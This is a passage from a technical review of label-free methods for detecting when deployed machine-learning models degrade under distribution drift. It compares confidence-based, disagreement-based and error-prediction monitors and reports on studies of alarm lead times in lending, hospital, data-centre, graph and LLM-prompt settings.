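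*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), the weakest estimator in the table, comes from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time and 90% of reference cases have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 84% of current cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 84%. ATC was made to estimate accuracy, so its poor results on the other two measures are not surprising, but even for accuracy it hardly improved on assuming no change.

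The ranking is less settled in other tests. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) simulated covariate shift in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* and found that the plain average of the model's confidence often beat more complex estimators, but that the order depended heavily on the case. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that confidence-based estimates have large errors for rare classes, because networks are calibrated differently for common and rare classes. For a lender with a default rate of 7%, an estimate can therefore be nearly right overall but badly wrong about defaulters. The paper's remedy is to calibrate each class separately.

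### Disagreement between models

Disagreement methods compare predictions from several models instead of relying on one model's confidence. Like STUDD, they use the fact that models trained on the same data tend to disagree where those data are sparse. When two models predict different labels for the same input, at least one must be wrong. Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains extra models to agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on the current inputs. It raises an alarm if the extra models manage to disagree much more often than they would on normal inputs.

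Detectron needs the training data and further training each time it runs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose *disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring* (D3M), which needs neither once the model is deployed:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single score. The network's ordinary prediction comes from averaging over this range.
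2. Draw a sample of held-out reference inputs, for example 50. Pick a random prediction for each input from its plausible scores, and record the share of inputs for which it differs from the ordinary prediction.
3. Repeat the random picks many times on the same 50 inputs and keep the highest share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on many other reference samples. The results show how high the maximum disagreement gets when nothing has changed.
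5. In use, compute the maximum disagreement for 50 current inputs in the same way. Raise an alarm if it is at least as high as the top 10% (or another chosen share) of the reference values.

Suppose three sets of random predictions for 50 current applications differ from the ordinary predictions on 4, 7 and 5 applications. The maximum disagreement is 7/50, or 14%. If only a tenth of the reference samples had a maximum disagreement above 12%, D3M raises an alarm.

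Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that lower accuracy: patients from different hospitals in a heart disease dataset, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and microscope images of lymph nodes from different hospitals. The table shows how often some of the methods detected the shift with 10 and with 50 inputs, at a significance level of 10%.

| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Photographs, 10 | Photographs, 50 | Lymph nodes, 10 | Lymph nodes, 50 |
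|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Classifier test | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

The two disagreement methods did much better on the photographs, where the inputs had changed only subtly. D3M was less consistent than Detectron. Its detection rate for 50 heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs.

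These shifts were all harmful, so they don't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. To test this, the researchers trained models on hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell, and every method detected the change. These results are encouraging, but the evidence on harmless drift comes from one dataset.

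D3M's guarantees assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Even when that holds, disagreement shows only that the deployed model could be wrong on the new inputs, so a model that happens to be right on them can trigger the same alarm as one that is wrong.

The method also depends on the kind of model. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) tested disagreement on ensembles of 100 decision trees that learn continuously from a stream, a popular choice for tabular data. For each batch, they reversed the ensemble's predictions and trained two copies of the ensemble on the reversed predictions, one on each half of the batch. They then used a KS test to check whether disagreement among the trees differed between the copies.

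The method worked reasonably well on artificial streams with known changes when its members were small neural networks, but with trees it was slow and raised many false alarms. On one stream with sudden changes, the neural networks took 490 cases on average to detect a change and raised no false alarms, while the trees took 2,000 cases and raised 18. DDM, which uses true labels, took 1,209 cases and raised none.

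Sá Neves and colleagues attribute the failure to how such trees learn. A tree adds new branches but seldom revises old ones, so training it on reversed answers can't easily make it disagree. They didn't test this explanation separately. Several of their streams change the rule that assigns the labels, which a fixed model can't detect from inputs. The neural networks' success on those streams therefore presumably depended on labels the ensemble had received as it kept learning.

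### Predicting the model's errors

An operator can also train a second model to predict where the deployed model makes errors. According to Badea and colleagues, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train such an error estimator on labelled data, then choose cut-offs so that most of the cases it marks as high-error do have high error. They track the share of marked cases over time while limiting false alarms.

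Badea and colleagues tested a simplified version, without tracking over time, in their X-ray study. They allowed at most 20% of the marked images to be false discoveries. Neither the share of marked images nor the average predicted error predicted harm to the Brier score better than the baseline did. But their error estimators explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images, so the test was hardly fair to the method, as they acknowledge. The approach depends on a good error estimator, because one that can barely distinguish good predictions from bad ones on familiar data is of little use on new data.

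A *suitability filter* uses predicted errors to make a decision about a whole dataset. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) summarises each prediction with twelve signals, such as the highest class probability and the gap between the top two. A logistic regression trained on labelled data converts these signals into the probability that the prediction is correct. The average of these probabilities across the dataset is its estimated accuracy.

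The filter then tests the null hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m, rather than the usual one that nothing has changed. It approves the model only if the test rejects this hypothesis. Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% on test data and 88.5% on current data, and m is three points, so the limit is 87%. If the standard error of the difference is 0.5 points, the estimate is three standard errors above the limit and the result is "suitable". If a smaller sample gives a standard error of 1.5 points, the estimate is only one standard error above the limit and the result is "inconclusive".

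Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions, with the margin set to zero. In the 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than three points lower on the new images, the filter never approved the model. It occasionally approved the model when the drop was smaller. When accuracy was more than three points higher, it approved the model over 80% of the time. The evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests, because they reuse 46 sets of images and three trained models in different combinations.

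The filter's guarantee holds only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated on the new data. In the example with groups A and B, accuracy was 90% before the shift and estimated at 87% after it. With a five-point margin and a large sample, the filter would approve the model, even though concept drift has reduced its true accuracy to 75%.

### Checking an alarm with a few labels

A small random audit can reveal such an error. Suppose the operator obtains labels for 100 current cases, chosen at random. The operator can reject the estimate of 87% at the 5% level if 80 or fewer predictions are correct. If the true accuracy is 75%, this happens about 90% of the time.

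Pouget and colleagues use an audit to adjust the filter's margin. They measure by how much the estimated accuracy exceeds the true accuracy on the test data (Δ_test) and on the audited cases (Δ_u), and replace m with

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_u

If the estimate is exact on the test data and 12 points too high on the audited cases, a margin of 5 points becomes −7. Approval would then require an estimated accuracy seven points above the test accuracy, and 87% is far below that. Pouget and colleagues left this adjustment out of their main experiments because such labels aren't always available.

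The same correction can improve the accuracy estimate, a method called *prediction-powered inference*. The operator averages the predicted probability of being correct over all current cases, then subtracts the average excess found in the audit. Suppose the average is 87% over 10,000 cases. Among the 100 audited cases, it is 88%, but only 76 predictions are correct, so the excess is 12 points and the corrected estimate is 75%. If the audited cases are a random sample, this estimate is right on average even under concept drift, because the audit labels come from the current population.

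The unlabelled cases help more when the predicted probabilities better separate right answers from wrong ones. In the example, every case has a predicted probability of either 95% or 85%, and the 10,000 extra cases add almost nothing. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.26 percentage points, compared with 4.33 for counting correct answers in the audit. If half of the cases had a well-calibrated probability of 99% and the other half 55%, using the unlabelled cases would reduce the standard error from 4.2 to 3.6 points. Getting the same reduction without them would take about 38% more labels.

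When an input alarm points to one group, the operator can concentrate labeling on that group. Suppose group B makes up 10% of the traffic and its accuracy falls from 85% to 70%. Overall accuracy drops from 94% to 92.5%, and a random audit of 100 cases would detect this only about 13% of the time. An audit of 100 cases from group B would detect the drop in that group about 97% of the time. The operator must then weight the result by the group's share of traffic, because an audit of the worst group doesn't directly measure overall accuracy.

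Labels from both groups also help identify the type of drift. If the audited accuracies are close to 95% and 85%, the new mix explains the overall drop, and the reweighted estimate was sound. If only 56 of 80 predictions for group B are correct, where 85% accuracy would give 68, something within the group has changed. That may be concept drift, or a shift within group B towards cases the model gets wrong more often. The operator can divide the group further to find out which, but each subgroup will have fewer labels.

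Labels that arrive on their own, even late, allow a continuous check. *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tests whether a model's *risk*, its average loss, has risen by more than a tolerance, and ignores changes that don't raise it. Such a test can use the betting method described earlier. Suppose the model used to get 10% of cases wrong and the operator tolerates up to 12%. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 2.08 after each wrong prediction and by 0.85 after each correct one. If the error rate is 12% or less, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the error rate has risen to 25%, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 50 labels.

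Such a test separates harmful drift from harmless drift by definition, because it measures the harm directly. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that it needs the true labels, even if they arrive late. For the lender, that delay is a year.

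## When input signals warn before performance falls

The lender could use that year if an input alarm reliably came before a drop in performance that the labels later confirmed. A signal gives *early warning* if it raises an alarm before labels could have revealed a drop, the drop then happens, and the signal raises no alarm when no drop is coming. Without the last requirement, a monitor with many false alarms would pass by luck.

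In the simulated survey in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a Jensen-Shannon monitor raised an alarm before performance fell, but only by chance. The first alarm came at step 2, and the model's precision first fell by more than five percentage points at step 6, nearly a week later at about 1.7 days per step. The input distribution stayed the same throughout, so the alarm would have occurred even if precision had not fallen.

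### Lead time and correlation

*Lead time* is the time from the input alarm to the moment when labels could first have shown the drop in performance. Researchers who already have all the labels often use a stricter measure, the time from the alarm to the start of the drop itself. The two measures differ greatly when labels are late.

Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 8% of salaried applicants and 18% of self-employed ones. When 20% of applicants are self-employed, its overall error rate is 10%. The self-employed share then rises by one percentage point a month. A test that compares 1,000 current applications with 1,000 old ones has a better than even chance of detecting the change in the fourth month. An alarm then would come six months before the error rate reaches the lender's limit of 11%, in the tenth month, and 18 months before labels could show it, because loans from the tenth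 month get their labels only in month 22.

If the share had jumped to 30% at once, the alarm could not have come before the loss, but it would still have come about a year before the labels. An operator with prompt labels can therefore gain time only when drift is gradual, while one with late labels can also gain time when the change is sudden, if the inputs change too.

Many studies report a correlation between the size of the drift and the size of the loss, which is weaker evidence of early warning. Two quantities that rise at constant rates for a year have a correlation of 1, even if the drift signal crosses its alarm threshold six months after the loss passes its limit. Comparisons between hospitals or between altered images, like those of Badea and colleagues, have no order in time. A correlation gives some reason to think a signal is related to harm, but an operator also needs to know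 when the alarm would have sounded and how often it would have been false.

### A study that measured lead time

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, measured how long alarms preceded a loss and included a harmless change as a control. They monitored a model that classifies *graphs*, networks of nodes joined by edges. A second program, the explainer, weights each edge by how much the model relied on it.

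The main signal, the *mass channel*, groups edges by how well connected their two ends are. It adds up the weight on the groups that mattered most in the reference period and raises an alarm when the total falls. A second signal, the *distributional channel*, tracks how the weight is divided among the groups. Fixed models compute both signals from the inputs, so neither can detect a change that does not affect the inputs.

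Performance here means *coverage*, which is how often the model's set of possible labels for a graph contains the true label. The sets are calibrated for 90% coverage. The loss counts as starting when a Page-Hinkley test, run on the true labels, detects that coverage has fallen.

In their artificial data, a positive graph could contain two dense clusters of nodes, A and B, and the model could usually recognise it from either. The drift first eroded A and later B. While B remains, the predictions can stay correct, but the explainer's weights change as soon as the model stops relying on A. The researchers therefore predicted an early alarm for gradual changes and no early alarm when both clusters collapsed at once. The table shows the results for the two channels together, with 30 runs for each change.

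| Change | Runs with an alarm before the loss | Median time before the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thins out | 87% | 14.5 steps |
| A's edges reroute through new nodes | 73% | 8.5 steps |
| A's nodes disappear | 93% | 13 steps |
| A's nodes disappear and unrelated edges appear | 70% | 8 steps |
| A and B collapse together | 13% | 0 steps |

The second row is less convincing than the others because the researchers added the distributional channel after seeing the mass channel fail on these runs. Alone, the mass channel raised its alarm 14 steps after the loss of coverage, even though its rank correlation with that loss was 0.66. Correlation with the loss therefore does not guarantee an early warning.

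When a change affected neither cluster and did no harm, the mass channel raised no alarms in 30 runs. The distributional channel raised one alarm in the ten runs not used to set its threshold. A general increase in background edges made coverage collapse in all 30 runs. The mass channel missed it every time, while the distributional channel detected it in 29 runs.

An early alarm also required a model that could fall back on B. The researchers tested this before any drift by deleting A from the reference graphs and measuring each model's accuracy. For the 18 models that stayed at least 96% accurate, the mass channel led the loss by a median of 29 steps in the runs where A's nodes disappeared. For the other 12, the median lead across three kinds of gradual change was −3.5 steps, so the alarm usually came too late.

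Longer transitions tended to have longer lead times (rank correlation 0.79 over 150 runs). Some of that correlation comes from the method, because the researchers measured both quantities back from the moment coverage fell.

A simpler signal, which ignored the model and used MMD to compare how many connections the nodes had, did at least as well in some respects. The researchers set each signal's threshold just high enough to avoid any alarm in the 30 harmless runs. At that setting, the simpler signal raised its alarm a median of 8 steps ahead of the loss across all the harmful runs, compared with 3 for the mass channel, and it detected the harmful increase in background edges every time. But at the default threshold, it raised an alarm in 87% of the harmless runs. An operator therefore needs a record of past harmless changes to set the threshold for such a signal.

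Szandala and Raczkowski then used a real network of Bitcoin transactions, where the model had to recognise illicit ones. They first introduced artificial drift in two stages. The first stage removed the best-connected neighbours of each transaction, and the second gave illicit transactions the features of licit ones. The mass channel raised its alarm a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell, and it raised none in 15 runs without drift. MMD on the connections led by 32 steps but raised false alarms in 2 of the 15 stable runs. These leads depend heavily on the schedule, because the researchers chose the delay between the first stage and the second, harmful one.

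The data also contain a real change, the sudden closure of an illegal online market. Neither the explanation signals nor the share of transactions that the model classed as illicit raised an alarm in any of 15 runs. After the closure, with one threshold for both classes, the model's label sets contained the true label for only 8% of illicit transactions. Coverage over all transactions still rose to 93%, because most transactions are licit. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested such warnings on real graph data where harm develops gradually on its own.

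Few other studies have measured lead times. *LEAD-Drift* (2026) reports an average of 53.6 minutes between alarm and failure, with every failure detected and 0.81 false alarms a day. At that rate, the chance of a false alarm in any given 54 minutes is about 3%, so luck can't explain the result. But the method uses performance indicators to predict failures of the monitored service, which is a different task from predicting when a model's accuracy will fall.

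Sanderink's work on stock rankings is closer to the lender's problem, but there the drift measure gave only a weak forecast of poor rankings.

### Prompts that change over time

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) provides large-scale evidence that performance can fall as input drift grows. The study uses the first request of each English conversation in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Its framework, LENS, compares requests from different times, user groups or places in 192 combinations.

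For each combination, they trained one language model on the old kind of request and another on the kind it would receive in use. GPT-4o then judged which model gave the better answer to each of 100 new requests. They repeated this with three base models. They measured the shift with MAUVE, which compares the embeddings of two collections of text and approaches 1 when the collections are alike. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

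| What differs between the requests | MAUVE | Old model loses | Old model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

As the gap in time widened, MAUVE fell and the old model tended to lose more often. An operator could reasonably treat a falling score as a reason to collect new training data. The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the average of the three loss rates in the table, not a 73% fall in accuracy. When only time differed, the newer model won about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

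A lost comparison also means only that the newer model's answer was better. The old model may have answered as well as ever, and its operator may have missed only a possible improvement.

Across different kinds of shift, a larger shift didn't reliably mean a larger loss. User groups differed less from each other than time periods did, yet the old model lost about twice as often in the user-group comparisons. This may be partly because the old and new models in the time comparisons were both trained on the earlier months, while the models for different user groups had no users in common. Seegmiller and Preum didn't set an alarm threshold or measure lead time, so their results don't show whether MAUVE would have fallen far enough before the answers became noticeably worse.

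### Hospital and credit records

In some hospitals, real changes in inputs have coincided with drops in model performance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their neural network predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. To monitor for shifts, they applied MMD to the network's outputs, and used a rolling 14-day window in a simulated deployment.

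Comparing the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data showed no shift, but the rolling window showed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's first lockdown. At one hospital, the monitor also detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests. After these changes, the AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases was 0.12 lower. A switch to a more sensitive heart test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift.

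These results link the monitor's alarms to actual drops in performance, but the shift coincided with the first wave, so it gave no advance warning. Any lead would also have been short, because a hospital knows within two weeks whether the prediction was right, and a 14-day window takes up to two weeks to fill with patients admitted after a change. The alarms were still useful as signals to update the model, because updating it after them significantly improved its performance during the pandemic.

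In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) tested whether shifts in patient data were associated with changes in model performance, though they describe their method as an early indicator of those changes. Using the records of more than 40,000 patients at an American hospital from 2008 to 2019, they grouped the years once by how similar the patient data were, and again by how well models trained on one year's data predicted deaths in the others. The two groupings matched more closely than expected by chance. Both reflected the hospital's switch to a new system of diagnosis codes, which coincided with a drop in performance.

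An operator in 2015 could not have drawn the same groups, because the method used all 12 years at once. The years are approximate, since the anonymised dates can place an admission a year too early or too late. The hospital also knew it was changing its codes, so it had a reason to recheck its models even without a detector.

In lending, Solozobov's study of LendingClub comes closest to showing an early warning. One input measure was in alarm before most of the rise in defaults, but it stayed in alarm for all ten years. Without a year free of alarms for comparison, the lender could not have told whether the alarm was related to the defaults.

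### Disk and job failures in data centres

Near-constant alarms are also the main problem in *McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024), which tested input monitors on two models that predict failures in data centres. One model used a year of hard-disk records, about seven million, and the other used 29 days of computing jobs at Google. The study divided the disk data into weekly batches and the job data into daily ones. It counted a batch as harmful if a random forest made significantly more or fewer errors on it than on its training data.

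They compared the KS test on all features with their own method, McUDI, which applies the test only to features of above-average importance to the model. The table also includes an imaginary monitor that always raises an alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two detection rates before it.

| Data and monitor | Drifting batches detected | Quiet batches recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
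| Disks, KS | 72% | 9% | 41% |
| Disks, McUDI | 69% | 44% | 57% |
| Jobs, KS | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Jobs, McUDI | 82% | 1% | 42% |
| Either, always in alarm | 100% | 0% | 50% |

(The paper calls the first rate "specificity" and the second "sensitivity", the reverse of the usual terms.) The KS test detected most of the drifts, but on both datasets it did worse overall than an alarm that is always on. Sample size is a likely cause, since the disk data contain more than 100,000 records a week, enough for the test to detect changes far too small to affect the model.

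Counting the changed features did not help either. Some batches on which the model did not get worse had more changed features than batches on which it did. An operator who ranks alarms by this count could therefore investigate the wrong batches first.

McUDI correctly identified far more quiet weeks in the disk data but made almost no difference for jobs. Its practical benefit was small in both cases. When used to decide when to retrain, it triggered retraining in an average of 23.4 of 25 disk batches and 12.5 of 14 job batches. In another test, labelling only the batches that raised an alarm saved 6% of the labels for disks and 9% for jobs, with nearly the same AUROC as retraining every time. Retraining could add little for disks, since a model that was never retrained had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for one retrained every week.

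### A loss without an input signal

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while only P(Y|X) changed. Unlike the data-centre monitors, the KS test had no change in the input distribution to detect, so no threshold could have produced a real warning. It still flagged at least one of the 22 features at 9 of the 21 settings, and all of these alarms were false, as were the Jensen-Shannon alarms.

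An error monitor could detect the loss only after the labels arrived. It raised its alarm at step 6 with immediate labels and at step 10 with labels a week late. The simulation stopped at step 20, before labels a month or a year late could trigger an alarm. Adding those delays to step 6 would put the alarms at about step 24 and step 225.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* proposes using the simulator before deployment to weaken one relationship at a time and see when the model fails. In 50 repetitions, precision fell below 0.70 once the link between work interference and treatment had weakened by about a third, although the estimate ranged from 21% to 44%. Halving the links for four other important features never pushed precision below 0.70 for long. The method identifies the relationship for which early labels would be most useful, but it doesn't detect drift. The lender could run the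 same test on type of employment and then track missed payments separately for salaried borrowers.

### What a benchmark of real streams can measure

Lukats and colleagues could measure detection delay on only one of their eleven real data streams, insect data with five sudden changes. The following table shows four detectors, each with the settings that gave the best combined score on that stream.

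| Detector | Changes missed | Average delay | Average gap between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 60% | 92 cases | 20,664 cases |
| SPLL | 20% | 133 cases | 5,185 cases |
| BNDM | 0% | 146 cases | 4,927 cases |
| CSDDM | 0% | 220 cases | 2,328 cases |

D3 had the best combined score even though it missed three of the five changes, because it detected the other two quickly and seldom raised a false alarm. BNDM, which compares two windows with a Bayesian test, missed none. For a lender with 1,000 applications a month, a delay of 146 cases would be less than five days, which is negligible compared with waiting a year for labels. The lender would do worse than the results in the table, because it couldn't choose the best settings after the fact.

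These delays measure the time from the change in the data to the alarm. They don't show how soon the change reduced accuracy, or whether it did, so they can't be converted into lead times. The metric also requires an exact date for each change, so it can't score gradual drift, which gives a signal the most time to appear before accuracy falls.

For the other ten streams, the researchers had only two measures of a detector's performance. Classifier accuracy favours frequent alarms, while the gain in accuracy per alarm turned out to favour detectors that raised very few. The two measures were negatively correlated on seven of the eleven streams. A detector's rank on either measure is therefore weak evidence that its alarms would warn a lender of a loss.

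The table below sets out what each study measured. Times before a loss assume immediate labels, so a label delay would add to them.

| Study | Signal | Outcome | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szandala and Raczkowski, artificial graphs | Model explanations | Coverage | 8 to 14.5 steps before the loss if gradual, 0 if sudden | One alarm in ten held-out harmless runs |
| Szandala and Raczkowski, market closure | Explanations, predicted classes | Coverage of illicit transactions | None | No alarm in 15 runs |
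| *LEAD-Drift* | Performance indicators | Service failures | 53.6 minutes | 0.81 false alarms a day |
| Sanderink | Features, scores and correlations | Quality of stock rankings | Forecast 10 trading days ahead | AUROC of 0.64 |
| Seegmiller and Preum | MAUVE on prompts | Comparisons lost to a newer model | Not measured | Shift and loss both grew over time |
| Subasri and colleagues | MMD on model outputs | Prediction of death | Not reported | Shifts coincided with the first COVID-19 wave |
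| Fernández-Narro and colleagues | Similarity of yearly data | Prediction of death | Not measured | Data and performance changed with the diagnosis codes |
| Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues | KS test on features | Change in error rate | Not measured | Most drifts detected, almost no quiet batches recognised |
| *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* | Jensen-Shannon, KS, PCA | Precision | None possible | Every input alarm was false |
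| Lukats and colleagues | Seven detectors | Dated changes, classifier accuracy | Not measured | Delays of 92 to 220 cases for the four detectors above |

### Conditions that favour a warning

An input alarm is most likely to precede a drop in performance when the new cases are of a kind that the model already handles badly. Ackerman, Dube and colleagues (2021) base a monitor on this idea in *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices*. They search labelled data for *weak slices*, which are groups of cases with an unusually high error rate, defined by simple rules such as an age range combined with a region. They then count how many new cases fall into each slice, which requires no new labels, and test whether the slice's share has grown, correcting for the number of slices.

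Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 30% of self-employed applicants with a short credit history and 8% of everyone else. If this group grows from 5% to 15% of applicants, the expected error rate rises from 9.1% to 11.3%. With 1,000 applications a month, the group would grow from about 50 people to 150, and a test would detect that change immediately. The same increase in a group for which the model is accurate would not require any change to the model.

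The method depends on finding the right slices beforehand. In census data, Ackerman and colleagues found an average of 187 weak slices, which together contained 94% of the model's errors. Slices can also overlap, so many can grow even if total errors fall. A kind of applicant absent from the labelled data belongs to no slice with a known error rate.

Input signals also work better when the drift affects features that the model relies on. This may be why McUDI worked better for disks than for jobs. The disk model gave above-average importance to about 7 of its 19 features, so ignoring the rest removed many irrelevant changes. The job model did so for about 9 of its 15, so there were fewer features to ignore. Two datasets are too few to confirm this, though. The lender should also keep some watch on features outside the model, because a fall in recorded job security could be the only visible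 sign that defaults will rise.

An early alarm also requires the current window to collect enough changed cases before performance falls. A hospital that compares whole years would learn about a two-month epidemic too late. Shorter windows respond sooner but contain fewer cases, and Kore and colleagues found that drift detection depends heavily on sample size.

A small sample can delay the alarm until after performance has fallen. The lender whose self-employed share rises by one point a month had 1,000 applications a month, and an alarm was likely six months before its error rate reached the limit. A smaller lender with 100 applications a month, and a reference window of the same size, would not have an even chance of an alarm until about month 12. By then its error rate would have been over the limit for two months, and its labels would still be ten months away.
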